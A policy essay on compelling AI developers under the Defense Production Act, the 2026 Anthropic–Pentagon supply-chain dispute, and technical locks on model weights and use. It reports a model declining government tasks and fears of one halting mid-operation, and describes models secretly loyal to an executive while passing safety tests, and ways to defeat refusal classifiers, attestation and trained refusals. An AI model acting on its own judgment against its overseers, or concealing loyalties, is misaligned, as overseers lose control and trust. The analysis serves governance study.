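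The president must also first find that the material is scarce and critical to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A developer could reply that its competitors would be willing to supply a model. By the time of the February threat, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

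Refusing an order would be risky because the Act carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which the court can grant within days. That would help the company much more if the government had ordered it to run the model than if it had ordered it to hand over the weights. The government would keep the answers it already had but get no new ones. If it had copied the weights, a court could not reliably recover them.

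### How long the Act remains in force

Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Congress renewed them for four months, then extended them to 30 September 2026 in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 2 September, the president signed a stopgap law that funds the government through 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

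That law also extended the Defense Production Act. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities the law renewed. The August draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Unless Congress changed that date before passing the law, the extension lasts about ten weeks.

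Another short extension is quite possible. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes several outcomes for the laws that expire on 11 December, including a stopgap into January or March 2027 and a larger package that would extend some of them for longer.

A separate bill would renew the Act until September 2031 and limit the president's use of its priority powers to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The limit would offer a developer little protection, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

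### From a threat of compulsion to a ban

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and, according to the National Law Review, was the first leading AI developer to deploy models on classified government networks. The Pentagon started using Claude, Anthropic's model, in March 2025. According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

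On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday, 27 February. Anthropic refused, and that Friday Hegseth and President Trump announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Rozenshtein had already said that it was difficult to call a company a supply-chain risk while claiming that its technology was essential to national defence.

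In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, covers the first rulings.

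| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocked the designation | 8 April: appeals court declined to pause it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge struck it down | 25 September: appeals court upheld it 2–1 |
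| Effect | Permanent injunction against the government | The ban stays in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the first law applied only to adversaries engaged in sabotage or subversion, not to a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites CNBC and Reuters.

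### The appeals court's reasoning

FASCSA defines the risk more broadly, as the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. In their view, a supplier could manipulate a product without having a bad motive.

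MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". He noted that Claude had declined tasks for government users. He also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments too. It held that the Pentagon could stop using Claude altogether instead of reviewing its uses system by system, and that the urgency justified letting Anthropic respond only afterwards. On free speech, the majority disagreed with Judge Lin and found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

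Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

The ruling could also apply to technical limits other than training. The National Law Review warns that a software company might count as a risk just because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. Key leases and outside key holders would give an AI developer a similar ability to stop the service. If the ruling stands, the government could treat these protections as reasons to exclude the developer from its contracts.

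On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor. It also challenged the lack of notice, the treatment of earlier due process cases and the finding on retaliation. It warned that the decision lets the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). On 18 November, the government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal question for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending at that point.

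### A ban is not an order to supply

The designations barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in defence work, but did not force Anthropic to run it for anyone. An order under Title I would have required Anthropic to supply the model.

The government does not appear to have issued such an order. The legal accounts describe Anthropic's exclusion and the two lawsuits over it, but no production order under the Defense Production Act. The administration did use the Act for other purposes in 2026. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, for example, describes a June presidential memo on voluntary agreements with arms makers. The courts have therefore not decided whether the Act can require an unrestricted or retrained model.

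The dispute does show that a large developer can refuse terms and survive being excluded. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars, but the appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might have given in at the February meeting. Baker observes that the possibility of an order under the Act can be enough to get a company to cooperate.

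### Restrictions fixed in attested software

A developer could try to make itself unable to offer the model for certain uses. For example, its serving program could send the model only the prompts that a classifier accepts. Removing the classifier would change the program's measurement, so the key service would withhold the key to the weights until someone approved the new version. If the developer can approve that version on its own, an order can require it to do so.

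The measurement also has to cover the classifier's settings. Suppose the program blocks a prompt when the classifier's risk score exceeds 0.8, and reads that threshold from a file the measurement doesn't cover. An administrator could change the threshold to 1.0, the highest possible score. The program would then block nothing, but its measurement would be unchanged.

Even a fixed classifier can enforce only rules that it can check from its input. A request to summarise one person's messages looks the same whether the police have a warrant for that person or are working through a whole city. A daily limit can help. If the program summarised messages from at most 1,000 people a day, covering a city of one million would take almost three years. But the government might evade the limit by dividing the work among many accounts or hiding which messages belong to the same person.

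Protecting users' prompts makes restrictions harder to enforce. If the government's prompts are readable only inside the TEE, the developer cannot check whether the government follows the contract. Any automatic check must also run inside the TEE, and its reports must not reveal the prompts. A developer that wants both privacy for users and limits on use therefore has to rely heavily on the classifier.

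### Approval by outside key holders

If several outside organisations must approve each program, the developer alone cannot remove the classifier. The organisations can also refuse to approve a new training program, which would block an order to retrain the model inside protected hardware. Only a government that can compel or persuade enough of them can get around this.

An order for priority service would not need the holders' approval, because it would not change the program. To control who uses the model, the holders would need the attested policy to include a list of permitted customers and require their approval for any addition. Even then, the government could use the account of a contractor already on the list. The holders could stop the service by refusing to renew key leases, but that would cut off every other customer too.

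American holders might also receive orders under the Defense Production Act. The Act covers services, and reviewing programs for a fee is a service. A court might let the government demand a quick review, but it is less clear that the court would let the government dictate the result. The Act would be much harder to use against a holder whose staff and equipment are all abroad.

### Models trained to refuse

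Refusals that a model learns in training are part of its weights, so they need no separate classifier. Anyone who can fine-tune the model or edit its weights can weaken these refusals. Requiring outside approval for training programs can therefore protect them, but only if the developer has no other copy of the weights.

Refusals are not fully reliable, however. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request 99 times in 100, and each attempt is independent:

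```
Chance of at least one answer in 100 attempts   1 − 0.99^100  =  63%
Chance of at least one answer in 500 attempts   1 − 0.99^500  =  99.3%
```

Real attempts are not fully independent, since the model may refuse for the same reason each time, but a user can reword the request. A government with priority service could make 500 attempts in minutes. The serving program could limit repeated attempts, but the limit would depend on whoever approves that program.

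The protection refusals give also depends on the task. A 99 percent refusal rate is a weak barrier to someone who wants a single dangerous recipe, because they need only one answer, but it would make the model unusable in a weapon that needs an answer every time.

### Once a copy runs on the government's network

A copy on the government's network may be out of reach of the people who were supposed to control it.

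| Limit | Who can change it while the developer runs the model | What happens on the government's network |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier in attested software | Whoever approves programs | It works until the government controls the key service or breaks the hardware protection |
| Outside key holders | Enough holders acting together | They have no control between key releases |
| Trained refusals | Whoever can fine-tune or edit the weights | They remain until the government can change the weights |

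An isolated network has no connection to an outside key service. The developer would therefore have to either install a key service inside the network, where government staff would run the machines, or use couriers to carry the server's attestation out to the key holders and bring the encrypted key back. With a 30-day lease, the couriers would make about twelve round trips a year.

On an isolated network, the server cannot get the time from an outside service. If government staff could slow its clock, a 30-day lease could last for years.

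The government would also have the physical access and the control of the host operating system that the TEE.fail attack required. Its specialists could forge an attestation in the same way, obtain the key, decrypt the weights, remove the classifier and train away the refusals. The developer might never find out, because it could not inspect a classified site.

Hardware for one copy would not be a serious obstacle, since the example's model fits on a single server with eight GPUs. The government also wants far more capacity of its own. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 defence budget.

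An installed copy would also address part of the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Katsas was concerned that the company could enforce its restrictions by training the model. The government could test an installed copy and keep that version. Later training by the developer would not affect it, but any refusals already in the weights would remain.

A developer that wants its limits to hold should therefore serve the model only from machines that it or independent organisations control, and not sell installed copies to anyone. If the government then demanded an installed copy under the Defense Production Act, the developer could at least argue that it had never supplied such a product.

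## Whether a developer should be able to refuse its own government

Suppose the developer in the running example keeps its weights only inside protected hardware, and three of five outside organisations must approve every new program or customer. Its own government then asks for something the system does not allow. Whatever its reason, the government will not get it unless the outside organisations can learn that reason and agree with it. A system that blocks an abuse of power can therefore also block a lawful and urgent request.

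### Contesting, declining and being unable

A company said to have refused a government may have contested an order in court, adopted a policy against certain uses, or been unable to comply. Rozenshtein's law article *Surveillance Intermediaries* treats litigation and product design as separate ways to resist surveillance. It calls resistance through design "technological unilateralism" and discusses how to curb it.

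| | Contesting an order | Policy against a use | Inability to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word? | A judge | The developer, until a law or order overrides it | Whoever can change the system |
| Can the answer depend on the reason for the request? | Yes | Yes | Only if outsiders can judge each request |
| How fast can the answer change? | Days to years | An afternoon | Perhaps never |
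| What if the developer's leaders give in to a threat? | They drop the case | They drop the policy | The system still blocks the request |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved a policy and then two lawsuits. WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic did not claim to be unable to comply, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about technical locks.

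A rough calculation helps show when a lock is worth having. Let p be the chance that an order is abusive, H the harm the lock prevents if the order is abusive, and B the benefit the lock blocks if the order is legitimate.

```
The lock does more good than harm if   p × H  >  (1 − p) × B
Break-even                             p = B / (B + H)
```

If an abusive order would do 100 times as much harm as a legitimate one would do good, the lock is worth having when more than about 1 percent of orders are abusive. If the harm and the benefit are equal, more than half of the orders would have to be abusive. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the harm and the benefit depend on what the government is asking for, so one answer is unlikely to suit every demand.

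H includes only the harm that the lock prevents. If a government could do three-quarters of the damage with another company's model, H falls from 100 to 25 and the break-even point rises to about 4 percent.

### Officials who no longer need other people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Today, a coup leader needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader would not need their consent.

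*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) makes a similar point about the American executive branch. Soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have strong reasons to resist abuses. An AI system would not fear prosecution, and a single system might eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies.

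In the running example, a server that generates 5,000 tokens a second can run 100 instances of the model at once if each conversation runs at 50 tokens a second. A government with 100 such servers could run 10,000 instances with the same instructions.

The risk of a coup is a good reason to make a developer unable to comply with such uses rather than rely on its promise to refuse. A policy against them might not last long, because coup leaders could threaten or arrest the developer's executives. Threats would achieve much less if the executives could not comply, although the outside key holders might then need protection too.

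It is a weaker reason to lock only the weights, because the same officials could order the developer to run the model for them. Even a lock on use would help little if an equally capable model were available elsewhere. Davidson and his co-authors instead recommend that developers enforce rules against misuse, check models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable systems among several parties, and that governments oversee AI projects more closely.

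### What government access costs everyone else

*Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann et al., 2015), a column by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, opposes laws that would guarantee the police access to encrypted data. It gives three reasons: companies would have to keep keys that they now delete after use, their systems would become more complex, and the stored keys would attract attackers. As an example of such an attack, it cites Chinese agents who broke into Google's database of surveillance targets.

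Only part of this carries over to model weights. A developer must keep access to the key anyway, so government access would not force it to stop deleting keys. Complexity is also a smaller problem, because only a few companies train the largest models, while Neumann and colleagues had in mind hundreds of thousands of software developers. But the danger of a concentrated target is greater, because one 32-byte key opens the whole model and a government copy of that key gives foreign spies another place to steal it from.

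Neumann and colleagues add that police want quick access, which would make it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders. A standing duty to produce the weights within hours would therefore rule out some of the developer's best defences against theft. A government could fairly reply that a single order, which staff carry out under supervision, adds much less risk than a permanent capability.

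They also ask which other governments would have to get the same access, and who would decide whether a country respects the rule of law enough to qualify. For weights, this argument is strongest when the other government is an ally. The United States would probably forbid an American developer to give its model to China, but might find it harder to object if Britain asked for the access Washington already had.

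Foreign customers also worry about government access, but a government copy of the weights would not reveal their prompts. A French hospital has more reason to fear a secret order to change the software or retrain the model it relies on. It could also lose the service altogether. In October 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, threatened to use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Locking the weights would not prevent such a loss of service. These concerns are therefore a better argument for protecting prompts and having outsiders review updates than for keeping the weights from the state.

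### Why elected governments should decide

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) accepts that a company may decline military work and that the Pentagon may then find another supplier. But he objects to companies constraining the government through the design of their products. He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly.

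Rozenshtein also asks readers to imagine that a different administration in 2029 needs help with asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, and that an AI company, such as xAI, refuses to provide it. He argues that the government should be able to leave such a supplier. The example is also a good test for anyone who favors a lock because they approve of Anthropic's restrictions, since a company whose values they dislike could build the same lock.

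The Pentagon makes a similar comparison with aircraft. NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'* quotes Michael as saying that a company that sells the military a plane does not tell it where to fly. In iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, he objects to any company making policy "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He also worries that a model might "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the terms of service.

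The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on access can be a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Outside key holders and short key leases would create this power, so their designers cannot dismiss the concern as a misunderstanding.

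Some of the Pentagon's conduct weakens its argument. Hours after declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it made a deal with OpenAI. iTnews reports that OpenAI's chief executive suggested the department had accepted similar restrictions. If so, the Pentagon cannot have objected to every limit set by a supplier. A Lawfare article calls making rules through such deals "regulation by contract" and notes that OpenAI announced changes to key terms on social media after a backlash.

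### Whether Congress and the courts are doing the deciding

Leaving these decisions to elected governments works best if the legislature has made some of them. Rozenshtein, who wants Congress to set the rules, says it has imposed some reporting requirements but no substantive limits on how the military may use AI. Surveillance law also predates software that can monitor millions of people at once, so a promise to use a model only for "lawful" purposes now permits far more than it once did.

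Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge existing surveillance laws and autonomous weapons policies in writing (*As Pentagon-Anthropic feud risks boiling over, military says it's made compromises*). "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. Anthropic replied that the offer came with legal language that would let the military ignore the safeguards "at will".

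Courts have not answered consistently either. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for excluding Anthropic "slim". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, contrasts the district court's finding of an "empty invocation of national security" with the appeals court's view that national security judgments deserve "more deference". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case. A developer can contest an order, but it cannot count on a judge to examine the government's reasons closely.

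Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request in a brief on 20 October. According to MeriTalk, they called the Pentagon's process a "sham" and warned that it would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor". They also argued that no company can keep its safety commitments if the Pentagon can exclude it over any safeguard it dislikes. But they considered the loss of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model harmful to national security. Their brief therefore supports a developer's right to set conditions and get a fair hearing, but offers little support for a lock that would keep the military from using a model.

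Rozenshtein also objects to relying on developers because a government can get an unrestricted model from someone else. In August, Michael named OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as companies willing to work on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein argues that only a law would still apply after the government changed suppliers. A lock could still be useful if one developer is well ahead of the others, since even a delay of some months could matter during an attempt to seize power. But its value would then depend on the developer's lead, which may not last.

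### The developer's own leaders

A developer's ability to refuse its government can also protect the wrong people. *Developments in the Law* (2018), a Harvard Law Review survey, says that technology companies have considerable discretion in how they answer government requests, and that this power "may or may not be to the public's benefit". Davidson and his co-authors worry about the heads of AI projects as well as officials. An executive could have engineers train a model to pass safety tests while staying secretly loyal to that executive, and then sell it to the military.

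Government inspectors are among the few outsiders who might find such a model. A lock that keeps them out but still lets the executive use the model without limits or logs makes this kind of takeover easier.

Supporters of locks can reply that the same lock could also restrict the developer's executives. Outside organisations could approve the programs that executives run and keep logs that the developer cannot edit. An auditor can test this by asking whether the chief executive could currently run the model without its usual restrictions and without leaving a record. If so, the developer has given itself a power that it withholds from the state, and it should not describe its lock as protecting the public.

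### An inspection after a serious incident

If the model helped someone break into a hospital's computers and patients died, a regulator would want to know whether the model would do it again and whether the developer knew of the danger.

The regulator needs the surviving records, the version of the model that was running, and permission to test it without its usual filters. It may also need to examine the model's internals. It can do all of this on the developer's protected servers, as with an evaluation under the EU's AI Act. Since B is large here and such supervised access would be of limited use to someone planning a coup, the case for the developer being unable to comply is weak.

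The outside organisations should approve an inspection program before any incident. The program could calculate a hash of the weights it tests, and the regulator could compare this with the hash that the servers recorded in their attestations during normal service. Without this check, a developer could present a better-behaved version of the model for inspection. The limit on exported activations that applies to researchers' tools should also apply to this program.

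A regulator that only wants to stop the model has an easier task. The developer can switch off its servers, or the outside organisations can refuse to renew the key leases. A lock would interfere with a shutdown only in unusual designs, such as a model spread among volunteers.

### A war that the legislature has authorised

If the legislature has voted for a war and the military wants the model for planning and missile defence, the government's democratic claim is much stronger than in the Pentagon's contract dispute. But a vote for a war doesn't settle every question about how to fight it, and may not address whether software is allowed to choose targets.

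If the outside organisations had to approve each customer, any three of the five could stop the country's military from using the model. Those three might be in Switzerland, Japan and Brazil, and the country's voters could not remove any of them. Their refusal would be harder to defend than one by the developer's chief executive, who is at least subject to the country's laws.

WTOP News describes Michael's scenario, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. No outside organisation can examine a request in that time, so the developer and the military would have to agree on permitted uses before they install the system.

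An open policy works better than a lock in this case. If the developer says in advance that it will not supply software for autonomous weapons, the military can buy from someone else before anyone's life depends on the product. The contract could also require notice before the developer withdraws. The government gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, which suggests how long a replacement can take. A developer could offer the same six months to avoid endangering an operation, though its model might serve the uses it objects to in the meantime.

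### A secret copy of the weights

Finally, suppose an official orders the developer to deliver the weights and tell nobody. The government could have legitimate reasons, such as hiding its questions from the developer's staff or keeping the model available if the company fails. But protected prompts or a protected copy on the government's own network would largely meet both needs.

With readable weights, officials could also remove the model's refusals, and no court or later government could be sure of getting every copy back. The legislature might never hear of the order, so the argument that elected representatives should decide does little to support the order.

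H is therefore large and B fairly small, so a developer's inability to comply is easier to justify for this demand than for any other. Officials could still argue that they, rather than the developer, should judge whether the alternatives are adequate. If the developer cannot export its weights, officials cannot get a copy without a law, but they can still take that argument to the legislature and ask for one.

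The justification also requires that the developer cannot secretly copy the weights for itself. If its founders can take the weights to a private server, the public has no reason to prefer their custody to the government's.

### Arrangements between full access and inability

A developer or legislature can apply different rules to the three requests. Each arrangement below allows some government access and prevents some abuses, but relies on courts and legislatures to act.

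| Arrangement | What courts must do | What legislatures must do | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation without export | Settle quickly what access an inspection needs | Give a regulator the power and staff to inspect | Inspections |
| Court approval in the quorum | Judge requests independently and understand the programs | Authorise a court to hold a share | Demands for weights |
| Delayed disclosure | Extend secrecy only rarely | Permit disclosure and act on what it reveals | Continuing use of the model |
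| Statutory limits on use | Enforce the limits against the executive | Pass the limits and update them | Surveillance and military uses |

Evaluation without export is the most practical option, since it only requires running approved programs on hardware the developer already has. Its weakness is that the developer helps choose the programs. A regulator should be able to submit its own programs, and a judge could decide whether the developer is objecting to protect the weights or to avoid embarrassment.

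**Court approval in the quorum** works only if nobody can bypass the court. If the court holds one of six equal shares and any three are enough, three of the other holders can release the key without it. To prevent this, the developer can split the key in two before using Shamir's scheme. In the earlier example, the secret was 7 modulo 17. A protected program could give the court a random number, say 10, and use Shamir's scheme to divide 14 among the five organisations, because 10 + 14 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. Recovering the key then requires the court and any three organisations.

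Like the other holders, the court would need a small key service to handle the 33 routine requests a day. A judge would act only on requests to approve a program that exports weights. If the court's service were reachable 95 percent of the time, requiring it would reduce successful restarts from 99.9 percent to about 95 percent, so the court would need backup machines.

A court share adds little if judges approve nearly every request that mentions national security, but it would at least create a record and require officials to state their reasons to someone outside the executive. Neumann and colleagues' objection about rapid access matters less here than in police work, because a government should rarely need a copy of a model within hours.

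Delayed disclosure lets the government keep an order secret for a fixed time. Every week, the developer could send several outside log keepers an encrypted entry reporting any order it had received or, in most weeks, that it had received none. Each entry would become readable after 180 days unless a judge extended the period, and outsiders could not tell from the encrypted entries which week contained an order. Britain's secrecy rules for technical capability notices would normally forbid the developer from truthfully reporting an order, so Parliament would have to change them first.

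Disclosure after 180 days might end an improper surveillance programme, but it would come too late to protect weights the government had already copied. Disclosure would also achieve little if the legislature ignored it.

**Statutory limits on use** apply whichever company supplies the model. O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban AI by default in "Protected Use Cases", perhaps including criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. To use a system in one of these cases, the president would send Congress a description of it, its safeguards, its test results and its permitted users. Congress would approve, amend or reject that deployment through ordinary legislation. Testing and most narrow AI systems would be approved in advance, and suppliers that knowingly helped with an illegal deployment would face penalties.

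O'Keefe acknowledges that a gridlocked Congress might be unable to make such decisions well, and proposes a research office that Congress controls to help. The executive can now go ahead if Congress does nothing, but under his default ban it would have to wait, which is safer for liberty but could delay useful systems. Congress would still have to pass the original ban, probably over a president's objections. The uses he suggests also would not cover a foreign war, although Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes other proposals now before Congress on military AI.

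The proposal would be a weaker check in a parliamentary system such as Britain's, where the government usually controls most of the votes. Court approval or a requirement for opposition support would matter more there.

These arrangements all become unreliable if the people who seize power also control the courts or the legislature. A technical lock with key holders abroad might then be the only protection left, but the developer could no longer install one safely. It would have to build the lock while its government was still trustworthy, and then explain to that government, perhaps for many years, why it could not have the weights.
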